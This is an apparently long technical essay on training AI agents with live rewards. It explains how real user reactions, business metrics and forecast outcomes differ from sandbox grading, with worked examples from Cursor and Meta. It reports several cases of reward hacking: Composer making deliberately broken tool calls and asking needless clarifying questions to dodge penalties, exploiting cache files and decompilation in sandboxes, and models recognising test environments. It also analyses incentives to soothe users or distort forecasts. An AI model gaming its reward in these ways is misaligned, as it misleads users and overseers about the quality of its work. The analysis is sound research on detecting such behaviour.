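# What changes when agent rewards come from real-world outcomes instead of sandboxed environments

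## What a closed training environment guarantees and a live one does not

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is updated so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have used this method at great scale to turn language models into agents, which are systems that choose actions and are judged by the results during training. Most of this training takes place in closed environments, or sandboxes. Engineers can reset a sandbox to its starting state, and the agent should have no way to change the source of its reward. Some companies have also begun to train agents in live environments, where the reward comes from real users, customers or markets, and the effects of the agent's actions remain.

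Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical task for a coding agent. The agent starts with a repository (a software project's files and their history), frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The agent's actions are reading files, running commands and editing code. When it stops, a grader runs the tests and assigns the reward, say 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The policy is the rule that picks each action. Here it is the language model, and a policy update is a small change to the model's billions of numerical weights. The engineers then reset the environment by throwing away the edited copy and opening a fresh one.

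A common update method, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries to fix a bug 16 times and 4 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. The update uses these differences as weights, making the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

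### Four things engineers want from a sandbox

The most familiar guarantee is the reset. If the agent wipes the project's database on its third attempt, the fourth attempt starts with the database intact. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a robotics paper, points out that the field's benchmarks rely heavily on an "oracle reset mechanism", while learning in the physical world continues from wherever the last attempt ended.

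Engineers also want a reward source that the agent cannot influence. The tests were written before training began, and nothing the agent types should change what counts as passing.

Then there is the absence of anyone who adapts. A frozen repository does not start to word its bug reports differently after a month with the agent. (Game-playing programs do train against opponents that learn, but the engineers own both sides and can rewind them.)

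Finally, a model in a closed environment can repeat a task many times without a bad attempt harming anyone outside the company. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for the code editor Cursor's in-house model, speaks of 16 or 128 tries at a single task. The computing time still costs money, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task.

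These properties largely explain where reinforcement learning has worked. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* and find that its successes with large neural networks share two features: the agent could practise at length in the target setting or a faithful simulator, and the setting changed little afterwards. Their example is an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes were harmless, and its developers then stopped updating it.

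### Why anyone gives them up

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known argument for leaving the sandbox. It mostly criticizes rewards based on human judgement. Much language model training rewards an answer because an expert approved it before anyone acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues, so the expert's understanding limits how good the agent can become. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than judge the recipe. Silver and Sutton also list profit, sales, visits and likes as candidate rewards.

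The argument about the ceiling is strong, but the evidence for it comes largely from closed systems. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof generated a hundred million formal proofs by interacting with a proof checker. In both cases fixed rules decided the reward, and the proof checker's standards did not change in response to AlphaProof. Silver and Sutton concede that simulation-era agents never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards, and they propose using feedback from users to correct the reward during training.

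A more practical reason is that people are hard to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's account of its live training, that a sandbox can reproduce the computer that runs the agent's commands much more easily than the person who instructs the agent. The usual substitute for that person is a second language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the same airline and shop customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. On an index of human likeness that runs to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared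 with one another, scored 92.7. The agent also succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found in a similar comparison that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The people in both studies were participants playing a role, so neither study is fully live evidence. Both studies also tested agents that were already trained, so it is an inference, though a modest one, that an agent trained on such easy customers will be poorly prepared for vague or annoyed ones.

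A third reason is that the agent may detect the simulation. Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's model, told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment and try tricks to raise the reward, so they behave differently in training than in production. This is an engineer's interview remark without numbers, but it fits what others report. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, even in a sandbox hardened against leaks, and that some recognised they were in a sandbox.

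Even a sandbox does not reliably prevent agents from manipulating their reward. In reward hacking, an agent raises its reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. The US standards agency NIST lists a series of documented cases in closed coding tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as their top requirement. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes agents in the developers' own training that found a published fix and copied it. The developers then had another agent search for exploits and kept repairing the environments until it could find none.

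They could do this because they controlled the environments and could repair and rerun them. Reward hacking therefore existed before live rewards. Live rewards change what the agent can act on to raise its score and what remains afterwards.

### Once round the live loop

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how working programmers respond to it in their editor, and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

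In live training, a programmer asks for a change once and gets one answer, so there is no group of 16 attempts to average over. The reward for that single attempt depends on the difficulty of the request and the programmer's mood as well as the quality of the edit. Repeated attempts are also riskier, since a strange answer now reaches a customer. Cassano concludes that live training cannot build an agent from nothing, because people will not use a bad one, and without use there is no feedback. Cursor trains in simulation first.

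A live environment cannot be reset, because the agent's actions change it. When a programmer accepts a coding agent's edit, colleagues build on it, and next week's request concerns code that the agent partly wrote. The company that deployed the agent can withdraw a version of the model within minutes, but that version's code remains in thousands of projects, and programmers keep the expectations they formed while using it.

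Software then records some of the change, perhaps whether the edit survived and whether the next message was a complaint. The record will probably omit a fault that surfaces three months later. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that deployed agents rarely receive a numerical reward and instead get text, such as an error message or a description of what happened.

Somebody therefore has to write a rule that turns the record into a reward, and the second guarantee fails at this step. The sandbox grader's verdict depended on the code, but in the editor the verdict depends on the programmer's behaviour, which the agent's messages influence. A confident summary of a faulty edit may prevent the complaint that would have lowered the score, without anyone tampering with the scoring software. Engineers could fix a sandbox that let the agent influence the tests, but they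 can't remove a coding assistant's influence over the user without defeating part of the assistant's purpose.

The update shifts the weights towards whatever preceded good scores from the users who stayed. The new version then serves people whose behaviour the old version has changed. Some have learned which requests work, and others may have stopped checking the edits. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes similar effects from recommender systems, which change who uses a service and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. Gazi and colleagues stress that settings also drift for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the average reward falls after a release, the new version may be worse or its users may have become more demanding, and the log alone is not enough to tell which.

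### The same difference in symbols

Write $\pi$ for the policy, $x$ for a task and $\tau$ for the full sequence of actions and responses in one attempt. A sandbox has a fixed collection of tasks $D$, fixed rules $P$ for how the environment responds, and a fixed grader $R$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

$$J_{\text{sandbox}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,P)}\big[R(x,\tau)\big]$$

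The policy affects $\tau$, of course, since it chooses the actions. It has no effect on $D$, $P$ or $R$. In a live environment all three can depend on the policy in use:

$$J_{\text{live}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,P_\pi)}\big[R_\pi(x,\tau)\big]$$

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced this framework for cases where how the environment responds and what it rewards depend on the policy. The tasks also depend on the policy when users change what they ask for because of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which none of these changes with the policy.

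Mandal and colleagues show with a small example how much the subscripts can matter. An agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and plays $a$ a fraction $\theta$ of the time. The rewards are $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$ for $b$. For instance, $a$ could be a free article and $b$ an advertisement, where free articles build the goodwill that makes advertisements bring in money. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and the agent plays $a$ a quarter of the time. Then $a$ yields 0.45, $b$ yields 0.55, and the average is 0.525. Training that treats these rewards as fixed moves the agent to playing $b$ every time. The goodwill then disappears, both actions yield 0.5, and the agent's average reward falls from 0.525 to 0.5. Further training on the new rewards doesn't help, because neither action now looks better than the other.

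Mandal and colleagues call that end point *performatively stable* because the policy is the best reply to the world it has produced. The mixture with a quarter of free articles is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it earns the most reward once the world's response is counted. This optimum is not necessarily a good target for live agents, because the extra reward comes from managing how the environment responds, and where the environment consists of people, that means managing people. Reward can rise because service improved or because users are easier to please, and $J_{\text{live}}$ does not distinguish between the two.

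### Four places a live reward can come from

User reactions are the quickest source of real-world reward. An accepted edit, a thumbs-up or an angry reply arrives within minutes or hours and can be traced to one attempt. But because the reaction comes from the person the agent has just been talking to, it is also the easiest reward for the agent to raise without doing better work.

Business metrics such as sales, repeat visits and cancelled subscriptions more closely reflect what the company wants, but they arrive later and have many causes. A good month may be due more to a price cut than to the agent. The agent also still influences the customers whose behaviour these metrics measure.

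Trading profit needs little interpretation because the account balance is already a number. The difficulty is that other people react to the agent's trades. As a large order fills, it moves the price for the remainder, and the traders on the other side are looking for patterns to exploit.

The remaining source is an event that the agent can only predict, such as an election result or a court's decision. The agent states a probability $p$, time passes, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use the logarithmic score as the reward:

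$$R = y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected reward for forecasting $p$ is $q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$, so the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. Specialists call a rule with this property strictly proper. The agent can't raise its expected reward any other way, because nothing it writes changes who wins the election.

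Turtel and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions about past events. The model saw only news from before a cut-off date. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and never saw the forecasts. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score (the average squared error, lower being better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The outcomes were real, but the training was offline and in effect used the past as a sandbox. The engineers could return to the same date as often as they liked and sample four forecasts for each event, and no forecast could affect what happened. The weakness of this setup is that information from after the cut-off date can leak to the model. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) needed several layers of filters to keep later pages from an agent that searches the web while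 it works on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting market Polymarket.

This safety depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces to a 1956 paper. Public forecasts often do influence events. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers another way, and a forecast of rising Covid cases can lead to measures that prevent them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, after which the newspaper's readers decide whether to withdraw their money.

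If the true probability depends on the forecast, $q=f(p)$, the slope of the expected reward gains a term, $f'(p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and an honest forecast no longer maximises the expected reward. For example, if $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$, a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, since announcing it makes the probability 60%. But the forecast with the highest expected reward is about 82%. Announcing 82% raises the true probability of a run to about 71%, which the forecast still overstates by 11 points. The agent gains because the logarithmic score is higher, on average, for events that are closer to certain, and the agent can now push the event in that direction.

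Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, whichever strictly proper rule sets the reward. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. They also derive an upper limit on the error that is proportional to the strength of the forecast's influence. An agent therefore has little to gain by distorting forecasts that hardly anyone acts on, but the incentive can grow as more people read them.

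## How outcomes are recorded and scored, and how agents exploit the gaps

An election has one result, which anyone can look up. A programmer's opinion of a piece of code has no such record, so a company that wants to train on it must infer it from what the programmer does next. The account that Jackson and colleagues gave in March 2026 of training Cursor's model Composer is unusually open about this step, and it includes two cases in which the model exploited the scoring. (SpaceX has since completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product now goes by the name Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

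### One training cycle

The cycle begins when Cursor's editor logs what users do after the agent answers. Cursor does not publish the rule that turns these events into a reward. Cassano told Sequoia Capital only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular answer.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, gives a better idea of what Cursor can measure. When Cursor compares two versions of its harness (the software that supplies the model with tools and context), it tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

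In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor's engineers collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from conversations with the current version of Composer. They convert these into rewards, compute the change to the model's weights, and test the new version. One of the tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the scores have not dropped significantly, the engineers release the new version and start collecting reactions to it.

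The speed matters because of how the update works. In its usual form, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)\big]$$

where $a$ is an action, $R$ its reward and $b$ a baseline, meaning a reference level such as the average reward. The average runs over actions that the current policy $\pi$ takes. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that the update will change. After the update, the logs describe what an older version did.

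Suppose users find the agent's explanations too long. Short explanations then score better in the logs, and an update shortens them. If Cursor kept training on the same logs, each further update would shorten the explanations again, even though users had complained about the earlier, longer ones. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshoot as a reason for keeping the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Cursor had already built a faster loop for Tab, its autocomplete system. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cassano says, however, that the processors sit idle for long stretches until fresh data arrive.

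Live rewards are also noisy. Cursor has no repeated attempts at the same request to compare, so it averages over very large batches. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Suppose 80% of edits survive, and a better version would raise that to 81.8%. With 1,000 edits from each version, the random error in the comparison is about 1.8 points, as large as the improvement. With 100,000 edits from each, it is about 0.18 points.

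Cursor checked the outcome with an A/B test, which randomly gives real users different versions. For Composer 1.5, the persistence of the agent's edits rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before users get a response) fell by 10.3%. The test gives good reason to think that the training moved users' behaviour in the intended direction. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Cursor gives no sample size, margin of error or starting level. The two quality measures also look much like the reactions that Composer's training rewarded, so an agent that had learned to produce good-looking reactions would do well on both.

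### Broken tool calls

Cursor's Composer model acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. An invalid call does nothing. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the negative reward.

Cursor does not give its reward values, but simple ones are enough to show the incentive. Let a success earn $+1$, a failure $-1$ and a dropped example 0. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ is worth, on average,

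$$p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so on those tasks the agent gets a higher average reward by making a broken call than by trying. With a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages $-0.6$ and a broken call gets 0.

Training can teach the agent to make the broken call even though a dropped example never enters the update and so never directly reinforces it. The probabilities of the agent's options must sum to one, so when failures make valid attempts at a hard task less likely, other options become more likely. The broken call can gain this probability because it is the only option that training never penalizes.

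A minimal model makes this exact. Let $d$ be the chance that the agent breaks the call on some task, and let training adjust the log-odds $z=\ln\frac{d}{1-d}$. Broken calls contribute nothing to the update. Valid attempts, which happen with probability $1-d$, contribute $(R-b)$ times the slope of $\ln(1-d)$ in $z$, which is $-d$. With a step size of 1, the average update is

$$\Delta z=d(1-d)\,\big[b-(2p-1)\big]$$

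If $p=0.2$, there is no baseline ($b=0$), and the agent breaks the call 10% of the time, one update raises the rate to 10.5%. After 23 updates, the agent breaks the call more than half the time.

The bracket also shows that dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, so whether the agent gains by dodging a task depends on which baseline the engineers chose. Suppose they subtract one average for all tasks, and the agent succeeds on 80% of its valid attempts. Then $b=0.6$, and dodging benefits the agent on every task with a success chance below 80%. Dodging the hard tasks also raises the average of the ones that remain, which raises the threshold. If the baseline is instead the average over valid attempts at the same task, $b$ equals $2p-1$, the bracket is zero, and on average the agent gains nothing by dodging. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes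 sampling several attempts per task in Cursor's sandbox, which makes such a baseline possible. With one attempt per live request, the engineers would have to estimate it some other way. Cursor does not state which baseline it used, so the threshold of 0.5 is only an illustration.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the calculation applies even without intent, as long as some feature of the request, such as a large and unfamiliar project, tends to accompany failure.

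A related effect appears in sandboxed training. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length because unfinished attempts are hard to score. The Composer 2 report cites a finding by Du and colleagues that this made outputs lengthen too quickly, although other groups had mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding overlong attempts at small scale, so it kept them in.

To fix the broken calls, Cursor began including them as negative examples. If a broken call earns $-1$, any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward. With a penalty of $-0.5$, the agent would still do better by making a broken call when its chance of success $p$ was below $0.25$.

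Heule and Katz sort tool errors by cause, because some are the model's mistakes and others come from an outage at an outside supplier. A penalty for tool errors that ignored the cause would punish the agent for the outage. The penalty can also have little effect in a long session, because one bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out. For Composer 2.5, the engineers added a correction at the step where the mistake happened.

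### Questions in place of edits

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This is harder to recognise, because users often want the agent to ask such questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so when it asked a question instead of editing, it avoided any penalty for bad code. Jackson and colleagues trace the behaviour to a quirk in the reward function that kept this incentive from ever reversing. They write that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nothing had been done.

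Cursor had earlier built a similar incentive into Tab on purpose. In the simplified reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one $-0.25$, and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, showing it has an expected reward of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so the model should show nothing when $p$ is below 25%. In live use, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the suggestions that were removed were mostly ones they would have rejected.

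Silence works in autocomplete because the programmer simply keeps typing. A question from Composer interrupts the programmer and leaves the work undone. A sensible reward would weigh that cost against what the answer is worth. If the answer would raise the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$, and the interruption costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile only when

$$2(p'-p)>c$$

With $c=0.2$, the answer has to add more than 10 percentage points. If every question earned a reward of zero, the agent would ask whenever $p$ was below 0.5, even if no answer could help. Cursor has not published the quirk or the corrected formula. It says engineers caught the drift through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

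The usual quality measures could easily have missed it. Imagine 100 requests, of which 50 are easy, with 95% of edits surviving, and 50 are hard, with 55% surviving. If the agent edits every time, 75 edits survive, a rate of 75%. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, about 61 of 75 edits survive, and the rate rises to 82% even though users get less done. Cursor's published A/B results do not include the share of requests that led to an edit, which would help readers interpret the survival rate.

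Tests before each release can similarly miss a gradual change if they compare each version only with its predecessor. A version that edits half a percent less often would probably pass, but after 100 such releases, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the editing rate would be down by 39%. The Composer 2 report mentions a test for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when the user only asked a question. That test wouldn't catch the decline, because a model that increasingly asks questions instead of editing would do well on it.

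### Missing and selective records

Both hacks are instances of a general problem. Let $S=1$ if an outcome reaches the training data and $S=0$ if it does not. The average reward in the data is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid S=1]=\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]}$$

The first term is the agent's true average. The second is zero if recording is unrelated to success, and missing records then only shrink the dataset. If failures go missing more often than successes, the second term is positive and the agent looks better than it is. An agent can therefore raise its measured score by improving its work or by changing which outcomes get recorded.

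Most users never say what they thought of an answer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied users react, the log contains 70 good reactions and 90 bad ones, so 44% are good. Now suppose the agent adopts a more soothing tone, and only 15% of the dissatisfied users complain. The share of good reactions rises to 61%, even though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

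Engineers can't avoid this by giving silence a fixed meaning. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Tab's training, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only looked away to answer the phone. (RLinf's reported gains are simulated. Its developers lacked enough users, so they had a language model score the suggestions.) Heule and Katz instead count it as a success when a user goes on to the next feature without comment. Both rules are reasonable for their products, but an agent can exploit either one.

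The people who do leave a record are also not representative of all users. Cursor reports that the top 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, roughly 17 times as much per person as everyone else. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. People supervising several agents at once may check each edit less carefully, though Cursor doesn't report on that. If every interaction counts equally in training, these users largely determine what Composer learns. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, code written in Privacy Mode never enters training and the mode is on by default for teams, so many company teams may be missing altogether.

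Even a complete record would reflect both the quality of the work and the habits of the person judging it. In a study of tens of thousands of users, Cursor notes that acceptance depends on both how well the code matches the user's intent and how readily the user applies generated code. Acceptance of agents' edits was about 6% higher for each additional standard deviation of experience. Experienced programmers may write better requests, or they may be quicker to accept code they can repair later, and the acceptance rate alone does not distinguish these explanations.

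Programmers also accept edits they know are clumsy when the code works and fixing it seems like more work than living with it. These flaws stay in the project, and the log records the edits as successes. An agent could even gain by making its edits harder to untangle, since programmers would then fix fewer of them, though I know of no documented case.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on users making such corrections. Its system at Tencent learns code completion from the text users finally leave in the file, on the theory that people responsible for the result will fix its flaws. The corrected text is more useful than a yes-or-no reward because it contains the right answer. In live use, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But when users leave a flaw because fixing it is tedious, the model learns to write that flaw too, and the acceptance rate is a poor way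 to detect this. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* makes a similar point about larger changes.

The 2025 paper cites Watanabe and colleagues' finding that project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 changes written by the coding agent Claude Code. It notes that a high acceptance rate for single changes does not show whether a project's quality declines over months of such changes.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

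Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they write, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that comparisons on live traffic catch versions whose output an automatic grader marks correct but developers find worse. A sandbox that relied on the same grader would miss them.

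Cursor's own cases fit less well with the argument that cheating in a simulation goes unnoticed. While training Composer 2.5 in a sandbox, engineers deleted features from software projects and had the model rebuild them. The model once used a leftover cache file to work out a deleted function's signature, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring tools, so cheating in a simulation can be detected if somebody examines how the agent got its score.

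In live training, users could run into failures caused by the broken calls, but the data pipeline discarded those examples. Cursor does not say how it discovered the problem. Each question may have looked reasonable to the user who saw it, but engineers noticed the drift towards questions because they were watching the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want. Users make hacking harder only if they notice the failure and react to it, the log keeps their reaction, and the scoring rule counts it against the agent. Suppose Composer writes a payment form that works in every way the programmer tries but has a security hole. The programmer accepts the edit and asks for the next feature, so it would be reasonable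 for Cursor's system to record a success. If someone finds the hole three months later, Cursor may already have released more than 400 newer versions of the model.

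## Quick reactions used in place of lasting results

Companies want agents whose work leaves customers better off, or at least keeps them as customers, but they learn whether this happened only after weeks or months. A security hole that surfaces after three months is an extreme case of this delay. Most companies therefore train on quicker signals, such as clicks or thumbs-ups. These are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the designers want.

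Lasting results take so long to measure that the delay alone would push engineers towards proxies. Cursor would have replaced the model many times before it knew which users had stayed for two weeks.

Lasting results are also noisy, because they have many causes besides the agent. Suppose a better style of answer raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 50% to 55%, but raises the share still using the agent a month later only from 50% to 50.1%. With $N$ users on each version, the random error in the comparison is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the share being compared. To shrink that error to the size of the improvement, engineers need 200 users per version for the thumbs-up rate and 500,000 for one-month retention.

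Even with enough data, it is hard to tell which answer caused a user's reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a reaction at the end of a long conversation may concern the last answer, an earlier one or something the user wrote. To see how much this matters, they took a public dataset of paired answers to the same prompts and removed one answer from every pair. A model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer. The experiment was small and offline, and it concerned reactions attached to particular answers. The researchers warn that prediction can be much harder for slow signals, such as whether users return.

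### Clicks in place of purchases

Advertising illustrates the choice of proxy well because advertisers usually know that they want sales. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests variations on ad text an advertiser has written. The advertiser then picks which ones to run. The model's reward came from the click-through rate, the fraction of viewings that lead to a click.

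Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clean signal. At a click-through rate of 3.1%, 100,000 views produce 3,100 clicks, with a random error of about 1.8%. If one click in 50 led to a purchase (an invented figure), the same views would produce 62 purchases, with an error of about 13%. A 7% improvement would be easy to detect in clicks but too small to distinguish from random error in purchases.

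Meta had unusually good data for judging how an advertisement's text affected clicks, because advertisers had long tested different texts with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues turned these tests into pairs of texts and used them to train a reward model, which scores a text by how well it should attract clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write texts with high scores. They had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

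The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so there was probably a gain, but its size is uncertain.

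Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain in the first result may come from having more texts to choose from. This makes it harder to judge how much the reward improved the writing.

Purchases per view equal the click-through rate times purchases per click. If clicks rise by 6.7% but purchases per click fall by 6.3%, the advertiser sells no more than before. A text that promises more than the shop offers could have this effect. Jiang and colleagues report a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they inferred this from clicks and did not measure sales. Clicks also don't show whether an advertisement is true. Jiang and colleagues list other things the reward ignored, including creativity, the tone the advertiser asked for and the variety of advertisements people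 see.

AdLlama was trained once, offline, on historical data, and never learned from clicks on its own texts. The study therefore shows that training on a real-world proxy can improve a language model's live results on that proxy, but not what happens when the model is repeatedly retrained on clicks on its own texts.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their signal. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive and related to long-term satisfaction.

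To check the last of these, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose ratio of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for differences such as how many prompts users sent that day.

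This is weaker support for hearts than it may appear. The comparison is between users, not between versions of the chatbot. Sociable people may both leave more hearts and come back more often, in which case a model that attracts more hearts need not bring anyone back. The possible effect is also tiny. In the live test described below, the best result raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, a rise of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the ratio means hearts per message, the odds of returning would go up by a factor of only

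$$1.08^{\,0.028/10}\approx1.0002$$

or about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the live test, so it is not known whether more users in fact came back.

Because hearts are so rare, the team trained a reward model to predict them, using a million conversations of which 10% had hearts, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. To test it, the team ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate how many hearts a new version would get before releasing it. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the test could not show what a model would do to raise the score.

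The team then trained three versions of a large model, Llama 3 70B. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models that had learned from expert annotators. They differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned real users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues' main results were as follows:

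| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The hearts come from the live test, and the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts. Han and colleagues give a 95% range of about 19% to 37% for the 28% gain and 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. These ranges treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. After a correction for this, the 28% gain would very likely still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

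Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because the score has no natural zero. The reward model learned from pairs of answers, and its training fixes only the difference between two scores. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of answers $A$ and $B$, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers $A$ is

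$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

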